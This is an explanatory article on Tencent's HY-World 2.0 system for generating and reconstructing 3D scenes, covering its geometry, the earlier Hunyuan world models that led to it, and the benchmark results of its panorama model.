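# HY-World 2.0: Tencent's open model for generating and reconstructing 3D worlds

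## What Tencent released and the concepts needed to follow it

HY-World 2.0 is a set of AI models and algorithms for making 3D scenes. The Hunyuan team at Tencent, the Chinese internet and games company, began releasing it on 16 April 2026. It can turn a text description or a single picture into a scene that a user can walk through on screen. It can also make a 3D copy of a real place from several photographs or a video. Researchers call such systems world models, meaning models that produce or predict an environment that a person or an AI agent can explore.

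Tencent's technical report, *HY-World 2.0* (2026), describes the methods. The code and trained models are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with a model card also titled *HY-World 2.0* (2026). The first day's release included the report, part of the code, and the model that works from several photos or a video. The models that invent scenes followed in May. CnTechPost's *Tencent open-sources HY-World 2.0 to turn text into playable 3D worlds* reports that Tencent also put the system on its own 3D creation website.

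HY-World 2.0 outputs scenes as 3D Gaussian splatting (3DGS), meshes and point clouds, three storage formats explained below. Other graphics software can open all three, which is why Tencent aims the system at game studios. Lin reported in *Tencent’s HY-World 2.0 moves AI beyond video into editable 3D worlds* that designers could use it to rough out maps and levels before refining them by hand. Tencent did not disclose whether any of its own games use it.

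### Generation and reconstruction

Suppose someone photographs a living room from the doorway. The picture shows a sofa, a lamp and the far wall, but not the back of the sofa or the wall behind the photographer. To make a room that a visitor can turn around in, a model has to invent those missing parts, which is called generation. It may put a bookcase on the unseen wall. The photograph doesn't determine what is there, so we can only judge the bookcase by whether it looks plausible and fits the visible parts of the room. A model given only a text prompt has to invent even more.

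If the same person walks around the room and takes forty photographs, most surfaces appear in several of them. Reconstruction means working out where those surfaces are, and it leaves gaps for anything the photographs don't show. The person can check the result with a tape measure.

Tencent's system chooses its task based on the input. It generates a world from text or a single image, and reconstructs one from several images or a video. *HY-World 2.0* describes earlier work as divided between generators that often lose geometric accuracy and reconstruction methods that cannot fill in what they have not seen. Tencent presents its system as the first open-source one to combine the two tasks. Its reconstruction model, WorldMirror 2.0, is also used in the generation pipeline, where it recovers geometry from images generated by another model. This is harder than working from photographs, because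 the generator may not keep its images consistent with each other, as photographs of one real room would be.

### From a pixel to a point in space

Both tasks depend on the same geometric calculation, which converts a flat picture into positions in a room. The calculation requires three inputs besides the picture.

- The camera pose is the position and direction of the camera in the scene.
- The intrinsics describe the camera itself: its focal length in pixels, and the pixel at the centre of its view.
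- The depth map is an image of the same size as the photograph, holding for each pixel the distance to the surface seen there.

An ordinary photograph has no depth map, so a neural network has to estimate one. The overall scale is ambiguous in a single picture because a doll's house photographed up close can look just like a full-sized room.

The documentation, Tencent's *HunyuanWorld 2.0*, includes a sample camera that will do for a worked example. Its focal length is 525 pixels and its centre is at column 320, row 240, which suits an image 640 pixels wide and 480 high. Say the right-hand end of the sofa appears at column 530, row 345, and the depth map gives 3 metres there. Tencent's convention measures depth straight ahead from the camera, not along the slanted line of sight. The point's position relative to the camera is then:

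- to the right: (530 − 320) ÷ 525 × 3 = 1.2 metres
- down: (345 − 240) ÷ 525 × 3 = 0.6 metres
- forward: 3 metres

This is still a position as seen from one camera, and a second photograph would give different numbers for the same sofa. The camera pose removes the discrepancy. In the documentation's sample, the camera stands 0.52 to the right of the room's origin, 0.03 above it and 1.20 forward, and it has turned about ten degrees to the left. Rotating the point by that turn and adding the camera's position gives (1.19, 0.58, 4.34) in coordinates that every camera in the room shares. In symbols,

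P = R · (D · K⁻¹ · x) + t

where x is the pixel (written as column, row, 1), K the intrinsics, D the depth, and R and t the camera's rotation and position. Doing this for all 307,200 pixels produces a point cloud: a set of coloured points in space that marks where the surfaces are. Points from the other photographs go into the same cloud.

The calculation also works in reverse, from a point in the room to a pixel in a new view. If the camera moves 0.6 metres to the right without turning, the end of the sofa is only 0.6 metres to the camera's right, and it shifts from column 530 to column 425. The wall is 6 metres away, so it shifts half as far, and the strip of wall that was just visible past the sofa, also at column 530, moves to about column 477. This leaves a gap between columns 425 and 477, where the new view includes a piece of wall that isn't in the original photograph. Geometry can't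 supply its colour, so reconstruction needs another photograph that covers it, while generation uses a model to paint it in, with the shifted points around the gap as a guide to where everything else belongs.

### Surfaces, meshes and splats

A point cloud only samples surfaces, so a viewer who moves close enough sees gaps between the points. A useful addition is the surface normal, the direction a surface faces at a given point. Software can calculate it from the depth map. It takes the 3D point for one pixel, draws one line to the point for the pixel beside it and another to the point for the pixel above or below, and finds the direction perpendicular to both lines (the cross product). On a wall 3 metres straight ahead, the points for neighbouring pixels are 3 ÷ 525 metres apart, or about 5.7 millimetres. An error of 5.7 millimetres between their depths would tilt the normal by 45 degrees.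 Normals therefore reveal bumps and ripples that are hard to see in a depth map, and Tencent uses them for this purpose both when it trains its reconstruction model and when it fits the final scene.

A mesh joins points into connected polygons, usually triangles. Two large triangles are enough for a bare wall. Game engines normally store geometry this way, and they can use the mesh's solid surfaces to detect collisions, such as a character walking into a sofa. Meshes work less well for a houseplant or the fringe of a curtain, where the surface is thin, broken or hard to define.

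3D Gaussian splatting represents a scene as a large collection of small, partly transparent coloured ellipsoids, called Gaussians or splats, instead of a surface. Bernhard Kerbl and colleagues introduced the method in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023). Splats can be stretched, so a long thin one can represent the edge of a shelf and a flat one can represent a patch of wall. In its output files, WorldMirror 2.0 stores each splat as fourteen numbers: three for its centre, three for its size along each axis, four for its rotation, one for its opacity and three for its colour. The original method starts from a sparse point cloud and a set of photographs whose camera poses are known. It renders the splats from each camera, compares the result with the photograph, and adjusts the numbers, adding or removing splats, until the two match. In feed-forward reconstruction,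 a network predicts all the numbers from the images in one pass, without this fitting.

To draw a pixel, the renderer projects the splats onto the image, sorts them by depth and blends them from front to back. *GeoQuery* (2026), a paper on reconstruction from few views, gives the rule in a form that comes down to this:

C = Σ cᵢ · aᵢ · (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th splat from the front, and aᵢ is its effective opacity at this pixel. The effective opacity is the splat's own opacity times a falloff that equals 1 at the splat's centre and shrinks towards 0 further out. The product of the brackets is the share of light that the splats in front let through.

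At one pixel on the edge of the sofa, the nearest splat is dark upholstery with brightness 0.2 and opacity 0.8. The pixel lies off the splat's centre, where the falloff is 0.5, so the effective opacity is 0.4 and the splat contributes 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. The other 0.6 of the light comes from behind it, where a pale wall splat with brightness 0.9 and effective opacity 0.9 contributes 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.486. The pixel's brightness is therefore about 0.57, a mixture of sofa and wall, and anything behind the wall can affect only the remaining 6 per cent. Because this takes only sorting and multiplication, with no neural network, a graphics card can do it for every pixel many times a second.

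Because fitting adjusts splats to match the colours in the training images, it can leave floaters, which are stray splats hanging in mid-air that look right from the cameras used for fitting but like smudges from anywhere else. Splats also have no solid surface for a character to stand on, so Tencent extracts a mesh from the finished splats and uses it for collisions.

### Panoramas, diffusion models and latents

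The concepts so far concern geometry that images already contain, but the generating side of HY-World 2.0 has to produce the images. It starts with a panorama, which shows everything visible from one point, 360 degrees around and 180 degrees from top to bottom. When the panorama is laid flat as a rectangle, each column is a compass direction and each row is an angle above or below the horizon. In the living room example, the far wall is in the middle of the rectangle, and the doorway behind the camera is split between the left and right edges, which have to match. The panorama shows what is behind the viewer but not what is behind the sofa, because it has only one viewpoint.

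Diffusion models generate both the panorama and the later views. In training, a diffusion model receives images with random noise added and learns to predict what to remove. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, guided by the text or photograph. Because the starting noise is random, two runs on the same photograph can put different things on a wall the photograph doesn't show, such as a bookcase or a window, and both results are acceptable.

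Denoising full-size images would be slow, so the model denoises a latent, a compressed numerical form of the image. An encoder makes the latent and a decoder turns it back into pixels. Tencent's generator of new views uses a latent with an eighth of the image's height and width, so a 640 by 480 image becomes a grid of 80 by 60 cells, each holding a short list of numbers. Most video generators also compress along time by packing several frames together, but this causes blur and distortion when the camera moves fast. To avoid this, Tencent's generator produces keyframes, a few widely spaced views along a camera route, and encodes each one as a separate image.

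### Stored worlds and video worlds

HY-World 2.0 produces an explicit 3D world, stored as geometry and colour. A visitor who leaves the living room and comes back finds the same sofa because the file has not changed. A video world model instead generates each new frame as the user moves and doesn't have to store a 3D scene, so whether the same sofa reappears depends on what information the model can still use. *Beyond Pixel Histories* (Garcin, Walker and colleagues, 2026) notes that existing interactive models typically have no 3D representation and a spatial memory limited to a short window of recent frames. Stored scenes are difficult in a different way, because unobserved regions must be filled in and the scene must be kept up to date as exploration continues, as Song, Yang and Zhang (2026) note in *World in World*. Tencent's model card lists a flat "No" for video models on 3D consistency.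 That is too strong for the field in late 2026, because three of the five best world models in *Orbia* (2026), a test of whether generated videos form a consistent 3D world, use explicit geometry as a memory while still outputting video.

### The four stages of generation

HY-World 2.0 takes four stages to turn one photograph of the living room into a room that a visitor can explore. HY-Pano 2.0 turns the photograph, or a text description, into a panorama of the whole room from a single point. WorldNav estimates rough geometry from that panorama and plans camera routes that avoid the furniture and show what the panorama hides, such as the back of the sofa. WorldStereo 2.0 generates keyframes along those routes, keeping them consistent with the panorama's point cloud and with views it has already made, so that the sofa looks like the same object throughout. Finally, WorldMirror 2.0 estimates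 depth for the new views, other software aligns the views with the panorama in one point cloud, and an optimiser fits the splats from which the final mesh is extracted.

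## How Tencent's earlier models led to version 2.0

HY-World 2.0 grew out of six papers that Tencent researchers, often with university colleagues, wrote between June 2025 and March 2026. Some of the models in these papers build 3D scenes, and others generate video.

| Model | Paper | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | June 2025 | One image and a camera route | Video with a depth map for every frame |
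| HY-World 1.0 | July 2025 | Text or one image | Layered meshes with separate objects |
| WorldMirror 1.0 | October 2025 | Photographs or video, with camera data or depth if available | Points, depth, normals, camera poses and splats |
| WorldPlay (HY-World 1.5) | December 2025 | Text or one image, then key presses | Interactive video |
| WorldCompass (HY-World 1.5) | February 2026 | A trained WorldPlay model | The same model, better at following key presses |
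| WorldStereo 1.0 | March 2026 | One image or a panorama, and camera routes | Several matching videos for 3D reconstruction |

Tencent changed the name of its world models from HunyuanWorld to HY-World along the way. HY is short for Hunyuan. *HunyuanWorld 1.0* (2025) describes the first version, which Tencent's 2026 report calls HY-World 1.0. By February 2026, *WorldCompass* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) was using "HY-World" for version 1.0, Voyager and WorldPlay together. It also shortened the name of Tencent's video model HunyuanVideo-1.5 to HY-Video-1.5, which suggests that "HY" is a general abbreviation and not a new line of models. The old name still appears in places, including the title of the documentation for version 2.0.

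### HY-World 1.0 cut a panorama into layers

Like version 2.0, HY-World 1.0 starts by making a panorama. If the user supplies a photograph, one model estimates the camera's intrinsics, and the software uses them to project the photograph onto the matching part of the panorama. A diffusion model fills in the rest. This model tends to repeat prominent objects in the photograph, so that one statue becomes several. To prevent this, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, lists these objects, and the diffusion model receives the list as things to leave out.

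To turn this single viewpoint into a scene with depth, HY-World 1.0 separates the panorama into a background, a set of objects and, outdoors, a sky. For the living room from the previous section, it would work like this:

1. The vision-language model names the things a user might want to interact with, such as the sofa and the lamp.
2. A detector and a segmentation model find the pixels that belong to each one.
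3. An image generator removes the objects and paints in the wall and floor behind them.
4. A depth model estimates the depth of each layer, and the software adjusts the layers to agree where they overlap, which keeps the wall behind the sofa.
5. The software stretches a grid of polygons over each layer according to its depth, which produces a mesh.

There are two ways to make the sofa. The simpler one stretches a mesh over its visible pixels, which gives it a front but no back. The other passes its picture to Hunyuan3D, Tencent's generator of single 3D objects, and places the complete sofa in the room. In both cases the sofa is a separate mesh that a user can move, turn or resize, and the wall behind it is already there.

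Tencent compared the worlds that HY-World 1.0 made from single images with those of two earlier generators, using BRISQUE, which estimates image quality without a reference picture. Lower scores are better, and HY-World 1.0 scored 36.2, compared with 45.2 for DimensionX and 51.8 for WonderJourney. The test views came from turning the camera through 90 degrees in 15-degree steps, so the scores reflect image quality when looking around a scene more than when walking through it.

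The method is weakest when a viewer walks through the scene. The third step supplies one painted surface behind each object, but the side of a bookcase or the room beyond a doorway may be missing from every layer. *HunyuanWorld 1.0* acknowledges both the hidden surfaces and the limited range, and addresses them with a final stage that uses Voyager to extend the scene.

### Voyager generated colour and depth together

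An ordinary video model outputs only colours, so anyone who wants a 3D scene has to reconstruct the geometry afterwards. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained *Voyager*, a video model that also produces a depth map with every frame. Since the camera route is known too, the calculation in the previous section can place each pixel directly in a point cloud.

Voyager estimates depth for the input image and uses it to turn the image into 3D points. For each new camera position, it projects these points into the view, which gives a picture and a depth map with the same holes. The diffusion model then fills in both. The depth map helps because a picture made from scattered points can be misleading. For example, parts of a far wall may be visible through gaps in a sofa, and their colour alone doesn't show that they belong behind it. Voyager stacks the picture and the depth map into one tall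 image, with a narrow strip between them, so that the model can use them together.

Voyager stores the points from finished frames and uses them to guide the next clip. Storing every point would soon add millions of near-duplicates, so Voyager adds a point only if no stored point is visible at that place in the view, or if the stored points there face away from the camera. The second condition matters when the camera goes behind the sofa, because points from the front still project into the view but the back needs its own. These rules cut storage by about 40 per cent.

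Huang and colleagues tested Voyager on WorldScore, a benchmark that gives each system an image and a camera route. Training with depth as well as colour raised the camera control score from 74.98 to 85.04 and the 3D consistency score from 68.86 to 78.58. The final model averaged 77.62, the highest of the seven systems compared. WonderWorld, which builds 3D scenes directly, came second with 72.69 but scored higher than Voyager on both camera control and 3D consistency.

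Voyager did much worse in a later comparison by another Tencent group. *WorldStereo* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used 100 images and more complicated camera routes that mixed turning, panning and moving. Voyager's rotation error was about three times that of the next worst model. It was also the slowest, taking 343 seconds per run on eight graphics processors (GPUs), compared with 90 to 162 seconds for the other outside models. The times aren't strictly comparable because each model ran at its own resolution and video length. The camera errors are a serious problem because Voyager's output is supposed to become one 3D scene.

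### WorldMirror 1.0 recovered geometry from images

HY-World 1.0 used other groups' models to estimate depth, and Voyager used them to label its training videos. In October 2025 Tencent introduced its own geometry model. *WorldMirror* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a feed-forward network that takes several images and predicts points, depth maps, surface normals, camera poses and splats.

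Unusually, the network can also use other information the user has about the images. It divides each image into patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of numbers. If the user supplies a camera pose or intrinsics, the network turns each into one more token. A depth map has a value for every pixel, so the network instead adds its information to the tokens for the matching patches. During training, Liu and colleagues randomly withheld each kind of extra information half the time, so the finished network works with any combination of these extra inputs, or with images alone.

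On 7-Scenes, a set of indoor scenes with known geometry, WorldMirror's points had an average error of 0.043 from images alone. This was slightly lower than the 0.046 of VGGT, the earlier network whose weights it started from. The error fell much further, to 0.018, when WorldMirror was also given camera poses, intrinsics and depth. Most casual photographs don't come with this extra information.

WorldMirror was weaker on outdoor scenes with moving objects. On the Sintel test set, its error in tracing the camera's path was 0.096, compared with 0.074 for a rival network called π³. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training data containing few such scenes.

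It soon became a standard tool for the rest of the team. WorldPlay used it to turn videos into point clouds, WorldCompass used it to check whether the camera in a generated video had moved as instructed, and WorldStereo used it to keep track of the scene between videos.

### HY-World 1.5 responded to key presses

HY-World 1.5 is a video world model. The user gives it a picture or a description, then presses keys to move through the scene. In *WorldPlay*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) set out to generate the video fast enough for interactive use while keeping places the same when the user returns to them. Earlier models were usually either fast or consistent, but not both.

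WorldPlay generates clips of 16 frames, each lasting two thirds of a second at 24 frames a second. If a visitor looks at the sofa, turns to the window for 20 seconds, then turns back, the model has produced 30 clips without the sofa in the meantime. To show the same sofa again, the model has to detect that the camera is facing it, find an old clip that shows it, and give that clip enough weight.

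The model receives each key press in two forms, as the key itself and as a change in camera pose (the camera's position and orientation). A step forward should cover much less distance in a small room than in a large landscape, and models trained on keys learn to move plausibly in both. But keys alone don't identify an exact position, so the software also converts each key into a preset movement or turn and adds these up to track the pose. Training on poses alone was less stable because the scale varied between training scenes. In a test on short videos, the translation error was 0.615 with keys alone, 0.287 with poses alone and 0.113 with both.

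**Finding the old clip.** Processing every past frame would take too long, so the software chooses a few clips before generating each new one. It takes the three most recent, which cover two seconds and keep the motion smooth. It also adds an older clip, chosen by how much its field of view overlaps with the new clip's and how close the two cameras are. When the visitor turns back from the window, the recent clips don't help, so the software uses the camera's pose to find the clip from 20 seconds ago. The model also keeps the first clip, which Sun and colleagues found reduces gradual deterioration. Because the number of clips is fixed, generating the next one doesn't get slower as the session goes on.

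WorldPlay's network labels every frame with its place in time, and frames far in the past tend to have less influence on the next one. After a long session, the gap between an old frame and the next one can also exceed anything in the training data, which causes visible faults. WorldPlay therefore renumbers the old clips it selects, so that one from 30 clips ago is labelled as only a few steps back. On long routes, this raised the similarity between the first and second views of a place from 14.03 to 16.27 decibels of PSNR, a pixel-by-pixel measure on which higher is better.

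Generation was still slow, so Sun and colleagues used distillation, training a fast student model to match a slower teacher in fewer denoising steps. Existing teachers had no memory of earlier clips, so a student that copied them would lose the ability to use its own memory. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the teacher a matching set of remembered clips, excluding the ones it had to evaluate. The resulting student needs four denoising steps. After further engineering, it produced 24 frames a second at 720p on eight Nvidia H800 data-centre GPUs.

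To test consistency, Sun and colleagues sent the camera along a route and back, then compared each frame from the return trip with the outbound frame from the same place. With WorldPlay, the two frames typically differed in brightness by about 11 per cent of the full range (a score of 18.94 decibels, where higher is better). The difference was about 17 per cent (15.37 decibels) for Gen3C, which stores a point cloud, and about 33 per cent (9.57 decibels) for Matrix-Game 2.0, which is fast but has no long-term memory. WorldPlay's 11 per cent is still noticeable, though some of it may come from the camera not returning to quite the same position.

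WorldPlay's videos last about 30 seconds, and Sun and colleagues describe longer ones as an open problem. Its way of choosing old clips can also fail when something blocks the view. Two cameras on opposite sides of a wall may point at the same area, but only one can see it.

### WorldCompass trained the video model to obey

WorldPlay also followed some instructions poorly. When Wang and colleagues asked for combined movements, such as forward and left at once, the camera moved correctly only about 20 per cent of the time. WorldPlay had learned by imitating videos, and this training never directly penalised wrong movements. WorldCompass added reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several attempts and training favours the ones that score well.

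Scoring a whole video gives little information about which part went wrong. WorldCompass instead generates the video up to some point, makes 16 versions of the next clip, and scores those. This also takes much less computation. Making 16 versions of a complete 16-clip video would require generating 256 clips, but comparing 16 versions of even the last clip requires only 31, because all the versions share the first 15 clips.

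Each version gets one score for movement and another for appearance. For movement, a 3D model such as WorldMirror estimates the camera's path, and the software compares it with the keys pressed. The appearance score comes from a model of human preferences about images. Wang and colleagues needed both scores because picture quality collapsed when they rewarded movement alone, and the model learned to make attractive scenes in which almost nothing moved when they rewarded only appearance.

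With both rewards, accuracy on combined movements in 381-frame videos rose from 19.7 to 54.8 per cent, and accuracy on single movements rose from 64.3 to 76.6 per cent. The test used the same kinds of score as the training, so part of the gain may come from the model adapting to the scorer, but a change this large probably reflects a real improvement in control. Wang and colleagues had no reliable score for how well the model remembered places or for gradual loss of quality. They found that too much of this training made long videos deteriorate, and limited the problem by training more cautiously.

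### WorldStereo 1.0 made videos for reconstruction

WorldStereo returned to building a 3D scene, but used a video model. Given one image, it generates several videos along different camera paths, and WorldMirror turns them into a point cloud. The videos have to be consistent, because if a sofa has wooden legs in one and metal legs in another, the reconstruction will be blurry.

Zhang and colleagues started from Wan 2.1, an open video model made by Alibaba, and added control branches beside it. The first branch guides the camera with a point cloud, which WorldMirror extends after each video. The point cloud keeps a sofa in the right place and roughly the right shape, but it is too coarse to preserve the pattern on a cushion. A second branch therefore finds earlier images that overlap with the new view. It places each one beside the frame it should match and restricts the network's attention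 to that pair. It also supplies the 3D positions of the points in both images, so the network can match each part of the cushion in one image to the same part in the other.

Sun and colleagues avoided stored point clouds in WorldPlay because errors in estimated depth can spoil later frames. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the point cloud for the overall shape and used earlier images to correct the detail. Their approach suits reconstruction, where the videos must be turned into geometry.

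They tested it on Tanks and Temples, a collection of real scenes with measured point clouds. The model generated four videos from one photograph of each scene, and they compared the reconstructed points with the measured ones. The F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect result, combines the accuracy of the points with how much of the surface they cover. The score was 0.447 without memory, 0.485 with the point cloud and 0.578 with both kinds of memory. A perfect score is unrealistic because the model has to invent whatever the photograph doesn't show. On a second set of scenes, the point cloud helped only when combined with the other kind of memory.

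Distillation cut the time for one video from 173 seconds to 9 on eight GPUs, but lowered the F1 score to 0.534. WorldStereo's larger shortcoming was its camera routes. When it worked from a panorama, it used preset movements from three directions and did not plan routes to find areas missing from the panorama.

### What version 2.0 kept and gave up

Like HY-World 1.0, version 2.0 starts from a panorama, but it no longer explicitly projects the photograph into it. That projection depended on the camera's focal length, which is often missing or wrong for an uploaded picture, and a wrong value distorted the result. According to *HY-World 2.0*, the new panorama model learns from examples how a photograph fits into a panorama and needs no camera data. The old method of making a mesh from the panorama now has a smaller role, producing a low-resolution mesh that WorldNav uses to check its routes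 for collisions.

Version 2.0 drops the layered meshes, which provided content behind each object. It instead fits splats to new views of the hidden areas. HY-World 1.0 could already export splats, but as an alternative to its meshes.

WorldStereo keeps Voyager's central loop, in which generated views add to a point cloud that guides the next views, but it does not generate colour and depth together. Zhang and colleagues argue that models that do so need a great deal of training data and may lose some of the general ability of the video model they start from. Version 2.0 uses WorldMirror for depth, so Tencent can improve WorldStereo and WorldMirror separately.

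HY-World 1.5 contributed less to version 2.0. WorldStereo has a different base model from WorldPlay, and although both choose old images by how much the views overlap, that method is adapted from earlier research. Version 2.0 finishes generating the world before the visitor enters, so the visitor can stay for longer than 30 seconds. Unlike WorldPlay, it doesn't let the visitor change the scene by typing an instruction while walking through it.

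HY-World 1.0 kept objects separate and version 2.0 does not, which is a loss for game designers in particular. Version 2.0 still identifies the sofa in the panorama, but it does so to plan a camera route around it. The final stage fits splats to the whole room at once, and the splats aren't labeled by object. A designer could drag the sofa to another wall in version 1.0, but in version 2.0 would first have to cut it out of the scene and repair the floor underneath.

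## Making a panorama from text or one image: HY-Pano 2.0

HY-Pano 2.0 generates the panorama from which HY-World 2.0 builds the rest of the world. Tencent starts with a panorama partly because, as *HunyuanWorld 1.0* explains, there are far fewer 3D scenes to train on than ordinary images. A panorama is an image, so its generator can use what image models have already learned.

A panorama also helps keep the scene consistent. If a system worked outwards from the living room photograph one view at a time, it would reach the wall behind the photographer from both sides, and the two versions might not match. Generating a panorama first fixes the view in every direction at once, so the later stages only have to add what is hidden from that single viewpoint.

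### What the flat projection does to a room

HY-Pano 2.0 uses the equirectangular projection, the layout of a simple world map with evenly spaced lines of latitude and longitude. In an image W pixels wide and H high, a direction θ degrees to the right of centre and φ degrees above the horizon lands at:

column = W · (1/2 + θ/360)

row = H · (1/2 − φ/180)

In a panorama of 2,560 by 1,280 pixels, one degree takes up about 7.1 pixels in either direction.

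Vertical edges, such as door frames, stay straight in this projection, but most other straight lines bend. If a wall stands 2 metres from the camera and meets the ceiling 1.2 metres above camera height, the ceiling edge is 31 degrees above the horizon at the wall's nearest point. About 3.5 metres further along the wall, it is only 16.7 degrees above, or roughly 100 pixels lower in the image, so the straight edge appears as an arch. When software later cuts an ordinary flat view out of the panorama, the arch becomes straight again only if the generator drew exactly the right curve. *GenRC* (2024), a paper on completing 3D rooms, shows ceiling lines that look straight in a generated panorama but become unrealistic curves in the flat view.

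The projection also stretches everything near the top and bottom. Every row has the same number of pixels, but the circle it represents shrinks towards the poles, so the horizontal stretch at an angle φ from the horizon is 1/cos φ. Things 60 degrees up appear twice as wide as they should, and things 80 degrees up almost six times as wide. All 2,560 pixels in the top row show a single point of the ceiling. Image generators learn mostly from ordinary photographs, which don't have this distortion. In *Squaring-the-Sphere*, Zuo, Cao and colleagues (2026) attribute poor geometry near the poles to this mismatch. Some other generators avoid the stretching by making six square pictures that fold into a cube, but the pictures then have to match along all twelve edges.

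### Placing the photograph without camera data

To project the photograph onto the panorama, HY-World 1.0 needed the photograph's horizontal field of view. For a photograph w pixels wide with a focal length of f pixels, this is 2 · arctan(w/(2f)). The sample camera from the first section, with w = 640 and f = 525, covers 62.7 degrees, or 446 columns of the panorama. If an estimator wrongly returned a focal length of 400 pixels, the software would spread the same photograph over 550 columns. The sofa would be almost a quarter too wide, and the diffusion model would have to generate the rest of the room around it.

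HY-Pano 2.0 skips the projection. It encodes the photograph as a latent, starts the panorama as a latent of pure noise, and joins the tokens of both into one sequence. A transformer then processes the sequence with self-attention, which lets every token take information from every other token. Each token produces two lists of numbers, a query and a key. Token i takes information from token j with a weight proportional to

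exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where q is the query, k the key and d their length. During training, the network adjusts how it computes queries and keys until the panorama tokens for the far wall, for example, draw on the photograph tokens that show that wall. No input specifies where the photograph belongs. For a text prompt there is no photograph to place, and the description guides the denoising.

Wu, Watson and colleagues (2026) had described this idea three months earlier in *360Anything*, in work led from Google DeepMind, and tested it more directly. They made training pairs by cutting flat views out of panoramas, with random tilts and random fields of view between 30 and 120 degrees. They also trained a version that projected the photograph using the true camera values. When they varied the input's field of view and tilt, image quality fell by about the same amount in both versions, so the learned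 placement was roughly as robust as placement based on the true camera values.

However, the learned placement does not estimate the camera's field of view more accurately. Wu and colleagues calculated the field of view that their model's finished panoramas implied for each photograph, and it was wrong by 4.9 degrees on average. MoGe, one of the estimators that HY-World 1.0 could use, was wrong by 2.9 degrees on the same photographs. Learned placement more likely helps because the model draws the photograph and its surroundings together, so it can make them fit even when the scale is slightly off.

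A model that redraws the photograph could change it. Wu and colleagues tested the video version of their model for this and found that it reproduced the input region more closely than Argus, an earlier model that received the projected video (a PSNR of 25.75 dB against 22.35 dB). Their model is also much larger, which probably explains some of the difference. Tencent has published no equivalent test of HY-Pano 2.0.

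### Training data

Tencent trained HY-Pano 2.0 on real panoramas and on scenes rendered in Unreal Engine, a game engine. The model learns natural lighting and textures from the real panoramas, while the rendered scenes add imaginary places and have exact geometry. *HY-World 2.0* calls the real collection "massive" but gives no count. For comparison, Zuo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on HY-World 2.0, later trained a panorama model on about 75,000 images, 5,000 of them rendered.

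A panoramic camera usually combines pictures from several lenses, which can leave a broken edge where they join, and the camera or its stand may appear in the picture. Tencent filtered out images with either fault, since a model trained on them would learn to reproduce the faults. It built on the filtering process for HY-World 1.0, in which software rejected images with watermarks, low resolution, blur or distortion, and human annotators then removed panoramas with visible seams, cramped spaces, oddly repeated objects or malformed people.

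Vision-language models tend to write panorama captions that are too brief, or that are repetitive and mention things that aren't there. So for version 1.0, Tencent generated detailed captions, used a language model to condense them to several lengths, and had annotators check them against the images.

### Closing the seam

The left and right edges of a panorama show neighbouring parts of the scene, but an image generator treats them as opposite ends of a picture, so a bookcase that crosses the edge may have four shelves on one side and five on the other.

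HY-Pano 2.0 deals with this in two steps. During denoising it uses circular padding, which copies a strip of the latent from each edge and attaches it beyond the opposite edge. The network can then use the left half of the bookcase as context when it draws the right half. After decoding, the software blends the pixels along the edges. Where two versions of the same strip have colours a and b, the result is

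(1 − w) · a + w · b

with w rising steadily from 0 to 1 across the strip. If the wall has brightness 0.9 in one version and 0.8 in the other, a visible step becomes a gradual change. Blending can't repair a disagreement about shape, though. Shelves at different heights would fade into each other and leave a ghostly double image, so the padding has to get the shapes right first. HY-World 1.0 already used padding and blending during denoising, and the blending of finished pixels is the main addition.

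Wu and colleagues trace the seam to how training panoramas are encoded. The encoder computes each latent cell from a small neighbourhood of pixels, and at the edge of the image it fills the missing pixels with zeros. Even a seamless panorama therefore gets a latent with a break at its edges, which the diffusion model learns to reproduce. To prevent this, they extend each training panorama with a strip from its opposite side before encoding, then discard the extra cells. This cut their discontinuity score from 9.92 to 3.87, while blending during decoding cut it only to 5.29. Tencent describes its own repairs as part of generation, so they may not fix the break in the training latents.

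Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Enhancing In-context Panoramic Generation via Geometric-aware Pretraining* that padding during training by copying the edge columns does not by itself indicate to the network that the copies are neighbours. They therefore also give the copies consecutive position numbers. *MoVerse* (2026), which presents a system for exploring generated panoramas, also describes padding and blending as incomplete solutions, because the network still works on a flat grid.

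*HY-World 2.0* nevertheless calls the result "perfectly seamless". Zuo and colleagues measured it on four sets of images and found a slightly worse seam than in version 1.0 but better geometry near the poles.

| Test images | Seam error, 1.0 (lower is better) | Seam error, 2.0 | Pole geometry, 1.0 (higher is better) | Pole geometry, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collected by Zuo and colleagues | 0.0154 | 0.0199 | 4.120 | 4.685 |
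| RealSee3D | 0.0080 | 0.0121 | 4.175 | 4.735 |
| Laval-Indoor | 0.0051 | 0.0094 | 4.105 | 4.680 |
| SUN360 | 0.0069 | 0.0106 | 3.877 | 4.369 |

They caution that differences between seam errors around 0.01 may be invisible, and most of the errors in the table are around that size. The 0.0199 error on their own images is the most likely to matter.

Their paper proposes a different layout, a flattened cube that repeats parts of the ceiling and floor beside each wall. To isolate its effect, they trained the same base model on both layouts. The new layout halved the seam error, from 0.0209 to 0.0103, but raised the pole geometry score only from 4.660 to 4.705. A good generator can apparently learn most of the stretching at the poles, and the seam is harder to fix. The complete system beat HY-Pano 2.0 on both measures across all four image sets, though some of the gaps are small.

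### How HY-Pano 2.0 scored

Tencent's own evaluation uses two kinds of automatic score. The first comes from CLIP, a network that turns images and text into lists of numbers and gives similar lists to a picture and a matching caption. CLIP-T compares the panorama with the text prompt, and CLIP-I compares it with the input photograph. Both use cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated.

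Q-Align is a vision-language model trained to rate images as people do, on a scale from 1 to 5. It gives one rating for technical quality, such as sharpness, and one for aesthetics. Tencent used it to rate both the whole equirectangular image and 12 flat views cut from it, and averaged the ratings of the views.

For panoramas from text, Tencent compared HY-Pano 2.0 with its predecessor and two outside models, DiT360 and Matrix3D. Higher is better throughout.

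| Text to panorama | DiT360 | Matrix3D | HY-World 1.0 | HY-Pano 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-T | 0.248 | 0.238 | 0.250 | 0.258 |
| Quality, flat views | 3.788 | 2.983 | 3.992 | 4.103 |
| Quality, whole image | 4.436 | 4.258 | 4.493 | 4.403 |
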